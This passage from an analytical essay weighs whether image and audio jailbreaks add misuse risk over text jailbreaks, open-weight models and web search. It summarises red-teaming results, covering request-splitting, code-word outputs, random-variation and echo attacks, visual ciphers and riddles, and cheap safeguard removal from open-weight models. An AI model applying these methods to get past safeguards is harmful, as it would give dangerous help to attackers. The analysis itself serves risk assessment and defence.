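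*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that further testing uncovered. One scatters a request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other makes the model disguise its answer, for example with code words for chemicals. Both exploited the use of separate classifiers for input and output, neither of which covered the whole exchange. The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Later versions added a low-compute first check on all traffic, and the final version uses the model's own internal activity for that check.

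The company paid outsiders to attack each version. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $35,000 in the later rounds. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give. To count as universal in the table below, it had to do this for all eight.

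| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

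These impressive numbers don't prove that the final system is much stronger than the earlier ones. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but if the attempts were independent, they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have produced about two, so finding one in the final system is little evidence that it is stronger than the two-stage system.

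Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier, two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty hunters, who were less well equipped, had found none in 569,000 attempts.

Text attacks on classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Someone who needs correct technical instructions might get little from a model this inaccurate, so for premise 3, these text jailbreaks are a poor substitute for an image jailbreak that leaves accuracy intact.

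It isn't clear how general this loss is. AISI's jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect attackers to find methods that cause a smaller loss.

### Why "every system broke" and "two systems held" are both true

AISI jailbroke every system it tested, whereas FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results differ partly because the two groups tested different models. AISI's December 2025 report covers models released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI ran its final tests in July 2026.

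The larger difference is that AISI's experts put in more effort, studying a particular system and changing their attack until it works. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that adjusts to the target's responses, because searching this way for every attack and request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, also says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

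There is little reason to think the newest models would withstand attacks like AISI's. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying, and thinks developers are far from solving the problem.

The two findings therefore matter for different attackers. A state weapons programme could hire people like AISI's red-teamers and wait several days for a text jailbreak, so a new image attack would mainly save it time. A lone extremist who copies methods from a forum may find that none works on Claude Fable 5. If an equally simple image attack did work, it would give that person a capability that text jailbreaks had not.

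Attackers with moderate skill fall in between. FAR.AI's expert had no inside knowledge of the models and no adaptive tools, only experience of what tends to work, but the expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random search. That experience mainly helped against models that were already weak. It made Grok and Gemini far easier to break but produced no universal jailbreak of Claude or GPT. The expert's attacks and the random ones also tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and weak model, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations.

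### What recorded offenders did

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do, but offenders may not use jailbreaks at all. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone actors used AI to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used it for combat and daily operations, and states used it in cyberattacks. They mention no adversarial images or sound, but they describe each case in only a few words and don't explain how the offenders got past refusals. The cases therefore can't show that text alone was enough.

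In one of those cases, researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violence. The group's use of six products suggests that it can switch between models easily, at least for the kind of help it wants.

Many offenders could also avoid a refusal by leaving out their purpose. When Timm and colleagues selected their technical requests, they rejected any that an attacker could reword to look harmless. In their example, someone who wants a gun to shoot a crowd could just ask how to get a gun. A model can't refuse every such question without becoming useless to honest people. For help of this kind, an attacker can type a plain question instead of using a text or image jailbreak, with no extra effort.

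This route is less useful for getting the most dangerous technical details, because the request itself reveals the purpose. Developers defend most heavily against these requests, and an offender would most need a jailbreak for them.

### How much room text leaves for images

These differences limit how much images can add. In the best result against Kimi K3.1 Pro, text jailbreaks succeeded on 99.4% of requests, so images can add at most 0.6 percentage points. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they could add at most two. Premise 2 clearly holds for both models.

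The same probably holds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal even if it fails on up to a quarter of a domain's requests, so images could raise the success rate by up to 25 percentage points. But an attacker who can choose among dozens of such jailbreaks will usually find one that works on the remaining requests, so the increase is likely to be much smaller. If some of the jailbreaks' successes needed a typographic image, images could add somewhat more over text alone.

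Image attacks could add far more risk on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ready-made text jailbreaks succeed on few of the requests in FAR.AI's five domains, so for an attacker limited to them, nearly all the success of a good image attack would be added risk on a one-system baseline. Image attacks could add less risk on subjects that these developers defend less. Davies's comparison of five hours with 10 minutes concerned an earlier model, but Anthropic trained and tested its classifiers on weapons questions, and there is no obvious reason they would stop requests about fraud or harassment.

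These rankings may not last long. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in later tests by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The attacks used prompts with instructions meant to change the system's behaviour. These could include attempts to hijack someone else's AI as well as jailbreaks, so the figures may not be comparable with FAR.AI's. New versions also don't always improve. Grok 4.5 eliminated the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks in most other domains.

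If risk is measured against what all available systems can do, an image attack on Claude Fable 5 adds little where Grok 4.5 can give equally good help with explosives for $164. AISI still argues for strong safeguards on the most capable models. It doesn't expect these safeguards to prevent misuse forever, because other developers will eventually offer the same capability more cheaply and with weaker protection. But the safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders prepare before that happens. During that period, the few models with the dangerous capability may also be the ones on which text jailbreaks rarely work, and an easy image attack on them could remove much of the time defenders have to prepare.

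## Open-weight models and web search as alternatives

Someone who can't jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with text could use an open-weight model or a web search instead. Premise 2 still holds if either would give that person the same help.

### Why safeguards come off downloadable models

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, with any classifiers and monitoring the developer adds. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these. The developer also can't ban the user or, as AISI points out, patch a weakness found after release.

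Refusal training comes with the weights, but it mostly changes how the model responds to requests and leaves what it learned from its original training data in place. A user can therefore train the model a little further to comply, which weakens its tendency to refuse without destroying that knowledge. According to AISI, basic techniques do this cheaply.

Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models comparable in capability to frontier models. She thinks many capable actors could do the same.

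Less capable actors may not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Modified models without safeguards were already widespread in August 2025, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*. A user can also leave the safeguards in place and use a text jailbreak, which is easy on models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Filtering the training data

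Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Researchers from Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used keyword lists and a classifier to find text on dangerous biology, removed it, and trained new models on the rest. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the filtering removed 8–9% of the data.

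The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 25,000 relevant papers. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred. AISI says filtering is more than ten times as effective against this kind of tampering as defences added after training.

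These models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and filtering may work less well at a larger scale. Filtering also can't affect models that people have already downloaded. Even with a filtered model, a user may be able to supply a paper missing from the training data and ask for an explanation.

Filtering seems less durable in biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than prose. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily withstand further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that some dangerous information may remain in a model's internal activity after filtering.

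The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing data if it is public. In that case, filtering delays or deters attackers but doesn't stop them. Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, reduce the skill needed to retrain the model. Most specialised biological models have no safeguards to remove. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models in its biology dataset but on only 1.4% of the other models.

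Filtering weakens premise 2 where it works. If open-weight models lack some dangerous knowledge that a closed model has, jailbreaking the closed model adds more risk than it otherwise would, even though filtering has reduced the total risk.

### What a lag of a few months means

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but their developers have not filtered out most kinds of dangerous ability. In December 2025, AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months. The four-month figure came from a collection of standard benchmarks. The eight-month figure, an upper bound, came from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at four months.

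For cyber tasks, AISI found in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns against extending the cyber estimate to other fields. This caution is justified because, as AISI suggests, open-weight developers may train more heavily for popular benchmarks, or their models may struggle more with long tasks. In either case, the lag in the ability an attacker needs could be longer than the average lag.

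A jailbreak of a closed model adds risk only for abilities that open-weight models lack, and only until they catch up. The table shows how long that lasts for a single closed model, counting months from its release:

| Attack found | Attack blocked | Added risk if open models lag by 4 months | Added risk if they lag by 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Month 1 | Never | 3 months | 6 months |
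| Month 5 | Month 6 | None | 1 month |
| Month 5 | Never | None | 2 months |

But developers keep releasing new models. An attack that works on each new one keeps adding risk, because the newest closed model always has some abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. How long an attack keeps working therefore matters more than it appears from the table.

Models can improve considerably in a few months. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. If it doubles every eight months, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. AISI has since found faster growth. If the length doubles every four months, a model with the same lead can complete tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long.

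Some attackers can wait for open-weight models to match closed ones. If a plot needs a year of laboratory work, getting the best model for one step six months late makes little difference. Delay matters more in a cyberattack, because defenders can use the closed model in the meantime to find and repair the same security holes, so there may be fewer left by the time an open-weight model can find them.

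### Restricted cyber abilities

In 2026, developers began to reserve their models' strongest cyber abilities for selected users. OpenAI's Astra is the obvious model for testing whether open-weight models are still close behind.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that open-weight models can match Astra's cyber abilities. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is from the same month. Both results predate AISI's first findings on Astra, published in September, so neither measures how far open-weight models trail Astra. If the earlier lag still applied, an open-weight model would match Astra between about January and April 2027. It could take longer if restricted access makes it harder for competitors to learn from Astra's outputs.

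Restricted cyber abilities are therefore not a clear exception to the pattern, but they make the months before open-weight models catch up more dangerous. During those months, an attacker who can't find a text jailbreak has no good substitute, so an image jailbreak that unlocked the restricted abilities could add a lot of risk.

To add risk, a multimodal jailbreak would have to unlock abilities that open-weight models and web search don't provide. If the public version of a model has such an ability but refuses to use it, an image might get past the refusal. If the developer gives a more permissive version only to approved users, an attacker also needs access to an approved account, which an image can't provide.

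### Does switching cost too much?

Even an equally capable open-weight model would not satisfy premise 3 if it were more expensive, less reliable or harder to use than an image jailbreak. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an ordinary home computer has, and removing their safeguards takes some skill.

However, users can rent access to a model that somebody else runs. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a comparison in which two researchers asked several models about preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models answered without a jailbreak or any modification. DeepSeek V4-Pro took under four minutes and cost five cents, while Kimi K3 took 27 minutes and cost 99 cents. An expert in the field graded both answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude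 Opus 5, whose answer cost $2.15.

The researchers used one harmless question and one grader, so their test can't establish how well open-weight models help with weapons. But it does show that people can get an answer without buying hardware or knowing how to retrain a model.

A criminal would also have to consider detection. A company that hosts an open-weight model could keep records of what its customers ask. Running the model privately avoids this but costs more. The developer of a closed product can also keep records, so the risk of detection gives a criminal little reason to prefer an image attack on that product to using an open-weight model.

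Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* offers some evidence of how people switch models in practice. It describes a platform that bypassed regional restrictions on Claude and automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to other models with more permissive safeguards. Its users could switch with almost no effort and didn't need to know which other models would answer, which meets two of the conditions that Williams and colleagues considered questionable.

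Another case in the same article shows that a substitute can be easy to switch to but less useful. A researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave only limited help. The weaker models were also Claude models, and the estimate is Anthropic's own, so the case is weak evidence of how useful the best open-weight models would have been.

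The objection that switching to another model has drawbacks seems weak when someone only needs questions answered, because anyone able to find and use an image jailbreak can probably also use a hosted open-weight model. The objection is stronger for long cyber operations, where a small difference in reliability at each step can determine whether the operation succeeds. A model that completes each of 20 independent steps 98% of the time finishes the operation in about 67% of cases, compared with about 36% for a model that completes each step 95% of the time.

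Developers rarely test what modified open-weight models can do, so the models' exact capabilities are also hard to know. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed standards for testing such models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all the standards, and most met none.

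### A laboratory trial of AI against web search

Web search is the oldest alternative and the easiest to use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a physical laboratory whether it gives the same help as AI models. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came close to comparing a successful jailbreak with a web search.

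Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

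Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that the models didn't have a large effect but says a precise estimate would need more participants.

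After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A benefit was more likely than not, but the models could also have reduced the success rate by a quarter. Participants with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

For attackers like these participants, a jailbreak of a mid-2025 model would probably have added little over web search. The result doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the separate tasks into one project.

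### Would newer models do better?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). A popular explanation for the disappointing laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing an experiment rather than reading about it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades and that carrying them out is the hard part. Students may need more than 50 tries to move liquid correctly with a pipette. If lack of practical skill is the main obstacle, neither a jailbreak nor a web search removes it.

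But some participants failed because the models were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of these succeeded.

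That is a success rate of 41% among people with a workable plan. If all 60 participants who requested materials had such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, but it suggests that better advice could have helped a good deal. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

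*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements in models were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. These are good reasons not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but they don't measure what a novice can do with a current model. No randomised trial of 2026 models in a physical laboratory appears to have been published.

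Web search compares much less favourably with models in studies of work on paper or a computer. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between how much participants used a model and how well they did at growing cells.

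In another comparison, by Scale Labs and several partners, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices limited to web search on computer-based biology tasks. *Novice Uplift?* criticises the headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy because accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 17%. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4.) The novices also didn't make full use of the models. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts, but recent models scored 55–61% on their own, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports.

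Most of the novices in that study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A plain request was usually enough for questions like theirs, so neither an image nor a text jailbreak would have added much.

Web search therefore looks like a poor substitute for AI in planning and answering technical questions, and it is uncertain whether it can substitute for models newer than those of 2025 in laboratory work. Premise 2 thus depends mostly on open-weight models. The trials don't test whether these are an adequate substitute, because the control groups had no AI. Testing the redundancy argument would require comparing people who use a jailbroken closed model with people who use the best open-weight model, and nobody seems to have done this.

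## Tests that compare images and audio with text

An image jailbreak of a closed model adds no misuse risk if a text jailbreak gets the model to answer the same requests, even where open-weight models and web search are poor substitutes for that model. Researchers can test whether text works as well by giving the model the same harmful requests typed, shown in a picture or read aloud.

### Random variations of the same request

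In the most even-handed comparison, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They sent each one to a model repeatedly, with small random changes each time, until the model gave a harmful answer or the tries ran out. In text, the changes affected spelling and capital letters. The images showed the request as written words, and the changes affected the background and the look and position of the words. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and a program altered features such as speed, pitch and background noise.

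These simple changes work because a model's answers vary by chance, and small changes to the input make them vary more. When the researchers typed each request once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Within 10,000 varied tries, Claude complied with 78% of the requests and Gemini with 50%.

Because the requests and the number of tries are the same in each channel, the bounds on added risk apply directly. With 7,200 tries per request, text succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and images on 56%. Text left 13% of the requests unanswered, so images added somewhere between 0 and 13 percentage points. If the successes were independent, images added 56% of those 13 points, or about 7.3. The other models allow the same calculation:

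| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Least and most that images add | Added if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 0 to 13 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | 0 to 6 points | 4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | 0 to 23 points | 8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | 0 to 8 points | 7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 0 to 39 points | 18 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 0 to 25 points | 13 points |

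Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on all six models. The last column probably overstates what images added, because requests that were hard to jailbreak with text tended to be hard with images too. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each one took, the rankings for text, images and audio were moderately correlated.

Some of the gain would also have come from extra tries alone, because an attacker who uses both channels makes 14,400 tries in total. In this method, success roughly follows a power law,

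−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. Fitting the law to GPT-4o's text results at 1,000 and 7,200 tries predicts a success rate of about 90% at 14,400. More text would thus have supplied about three of the seven points that images add if the successes are independent.

Random typos are also much weaker than the best text jailbreaks. The researchers repeated the test with a reusable opening passage in front of each request. They chose the passage separately for each model and channel. With 6,000 tries on GPT-4o, text attacks succeeded on 96.9% of requests and image attacks on 81.8%, so adding images could raise the text success rate by at most 3.1 points.

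Gemini 1.5 Flash is the exception. With an opening passage, images succeeded on every request and text on 93.7%. Two success rates rarely determine the added share exactly, but these do, because images must have succeeded on every request where text failed. Images added 6.3 percentage points, or ten of the 159 requests.

### Audio

Audio worked better than images against the Gemini models. With 7,200 tries, 59% of spoken requests succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 48% and 61% for text. So at least 11% of the requests on Pro and 10% on Flash succeeded with audio but not with text. Doubling the number of text tries to 14,400 probably wouldn't have matched audio, since extrapolating the power law gives about 54% for Pro and 67% for Flash.

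When the researchers added opening passages, the gap between audio and text on Gemini 1.5 Pro widened to 30.8 points, with audio at 87.4% and text at 56.6%. On Flash, the same change almost eliminated audio's advantage, with audio at 94.3% and text at 93.7%.

Spoken jailbreaks succeeded on 71% of requests to OpenAI's voice service for GPT-4o, while typed jailbreaks succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o. This comparison is less controlled, because the voice service may run a different version of the model.

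A further test by Hughes and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the channel. An automated search on Gemini 1.5 Flash, run in both text and audio, produced 164 opening passages that each worked on at least three of a batch of four requests. The researchers then tried every passage both typed and spoken:

- On Flash, 161 of the 164 worked better spoken than typed, and the average success rate was 33.8% spoken and 5.4% typed.
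- 44 passages worked on more than 10% of requests to Flash when spoken and on none when typed.
- On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the averages were 5.8% spoken and 1.4% typed.

A likely explanation is that Google had trained these models more thoroughly to refuse typed requests than spoken ones. An attacker who typed these passages would have learned very little about how well they worked when spoken.

However, the altered recordings were fragile. A single alteration, such as a change of pitch, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. The researchers also tried 480 random combinations of alterations on every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of them. When they played a successful recording to the model again, it worked only 15% of the time on average, compared with 30% for a successful text and 25% for a successful image. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying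 the same alterations made a recording about a tenth as reliable. An attacker therefore had to search for new alterations for each request, unless an opening passage was mostly responsible for the jailbreak.

In 2025, *Beyond Text* tested the newer audio models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o. Its requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are closer to serious misuse than most of the requests in HarmBench. When a synthetic voice read these requests unaltered, 25% succeeded on the GPT-4o version and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding an echo raised the rate to 74% on the GPT-4o version, and 75% succeeded with an echo on Gemini 2.5 Flash. More general harmful requests mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when the audio was altered.

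These figures don't measure what audio adds to text. *Beyond Text* contrasts the 74% with a 0% success rate for typed requests to GPT-4o. The typed requests appear to have gone to the ordinary GPT-4o, as part of the image tests, while the spoken ones went to the separate audio version. The audio version might have answered many of the same requests if someone had typed them. Enkrypt AI, the company behind the paper, sells AI security products. The paper also relied on a single judge model to classify answers as harmful. The effect of the echo is more convincing than the contrast with text, because the success rates with and without the echo come from the same audio model.

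### Matched pairs written by people

Human attackers write prompts with a strategy instead of making thousands of random changes. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) tested such prompts in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a study for Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They had 26 experienced red-teamers write 726 prompts in 363 pairs. One prompt in each pair combined text with an image, and the other used the same strategy, such as role play, in text alone. The prompts sought help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour.

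Seventeen annotators rated the answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had produced them or whether the prompt had included an image. Text was slightly more effective overall, with a success rate of 35%, compared with 31% for prompts with images. The team has since put the same prompts to the successors of all four models:

| Model | Prompts with an image | Text-only prompts |
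|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Text-only prompts were much more effective than prompts with images on GPT-4o, but that lead had disappeared by GPT-5, mostly because prompts with images became more effective. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave far fewer flat refusals than their predecessors, so their developers may have made them more willing to engage in general. Results on older models are therefore a poor guide to which type of prompt works better now.

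The first-phase figures for single models are uncertain because the team's two publications differ on them. The table above uses the 2025 figures for the four older models. The later publication gives GPT-4o's text rate as 30% in a table but about 4% in the main text, and it gives Pixtral 12B's rate with images as both 61% and 72%. Both publications report the same overall rates of 35% and 31%, and the later one's figures for the newer models are consistent.

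The success rates also count ratings of mild harm, since they match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". If only "very harmful" and "extremely harmful" ratings count, the overall rates fall to 19% for text-only prompts and 16% for prompts with images. Text-only prompts still have the higher rate on the same three of the four original models. The formula for added risk can't be applied to these rates because they count ratings rather than requests.

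A bigger limitation is that in 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the picture was harmless and the typed text was harmful. Only 89 put the request into the image as words, and the other 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The study therefore mainly tests whether adding a picture to harmful text changes the response. It provides less evidence about attacks that use the image to hide the request, which are the ones most likely to exploit weak refusal training for images.

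### Ciphers, riddles and replaced words

Azulay and colleagues tested images that hide the request, and built text versions of the attacks for comparison. For the symbol cipher, the text version uses invented words with a key. For the two replacement attacks, it is a set of sentences in which a harmless word replaces the harmful one. For the analogies, it is a riddle.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests, compared with 10.7% for the textual cipher. Azulay and colleagues cite this result in their abstract as an example of the gap between text and image safety. On the same model, the riddles had the opposite pattern, succeeding on 39.6% of requests as text and 13.8% as images.

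Textual riddles had a higher success rate than visual ones on all five models tested with both. This is partly because the models more often misinterpreted the visual riddles, which were more abstract. An attack that fails for this reason is weak evidence of safety, because a later model with better visual reasoning might solve the riddle and comply.

Anyone trying to estimate added risk should compare the best text attack with the best image attack on each model:

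| Model | Best text attack | Best image attack | Least and most that images add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% (riddle) | 45.9% (FigStep) | 6.3 to 45.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% (cipher) | 97.5% (cipher) | 8.2 to 10.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% (riddle) | 14.4% (replaced text) | 0 to 14.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% (cipher) | 86.2% (cipher) | 0 to 13.2 points |
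| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% (cipher) | 87.4% (cipher) | 2.5 to 15.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% (replaced word) | 48.6% (replaced text) | 29.6 to 48.6 points |

Image attacks lead on four of the six models, but by a wide margin only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best image attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 was FigStep, an older typographic attack, rather than any of the four new ones. FigStep succeeded on only 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2.

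The comparison is uneven. There were nine image attacks and only three text attacks, so images had more chances to produce a high score. But the text riddles could get more tries per request. Most attacks got five, while a riddle attack counted as successful if any combination of the candidate riddles worked. With three candidates for each of up to four concepts, a request could have up to 81 combinations. Without the riddles, the best text rate would fall to 10.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16.9% on GPT-5.2.

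The textual riddle result is also missing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which images had their largest lead. On the other five models, textual riddles succeeded between 1.3 and 2.9 times as often as visual ones. Visual riddles succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at the same ratios textual riddles would succeed on roughly 8–18%, which is still below the rate for the best image attack.

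An attacker could also try all three text attacks in turn. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded on 39.6%, 10.7% and 8.1% of requests, so at least one succeeded on between 39.6% and 58.4%, depending on how much they overlapped. FigStep, an image attack, succeeded on 45.9%, which is within that range, so it may have succeeded only on requests where a text attack also did. The image attacks with small leads on Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B may likewise have added nothing to the three text attacks combined.

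Only on Gemini 3.1 Pro must the best image attack have added something. The two text attacks tested there could have unlocked at most 34.1% of the requests between them, which leaves at least 14.5 points for images. (This is approximate, because the replacement attacks seem to have covered slightly fewer requests than the ciphers did.)

### Why the matched text attack is the wrong baseline

A matched text attack can show whether the channel itself affects a model's refusals. The cipher results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that it does, and developers can use such results to find gaps in their refusal training. But someone who wants harmful help has no reason to use the text version of an image attack when another text attack works better.

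How much an image attack appears to add can depend on which text attack is the baseline. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher scored at least 30 percentage points higher than the textual cipher, but only 1.3 points higher than the textual riddle, a difference of two requests out of 159. It may have added nothing beyond the three text attacks combined.

The best text attack tested in a paper can be much weaker than the best one available. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful text attack that Azulay and colleagues tried worked on 19% of requests. Timm and colleagues later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model, so better text attacks probably exist, although some of those jailbreaks may have used typographic images. The lead of almost 30 points that images had over text on this model is probably due more to weak text attacks than to anything special about images. An attacker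 with a collection like the one Timm and colleagues found would have much less use for an image than that lead suggests.

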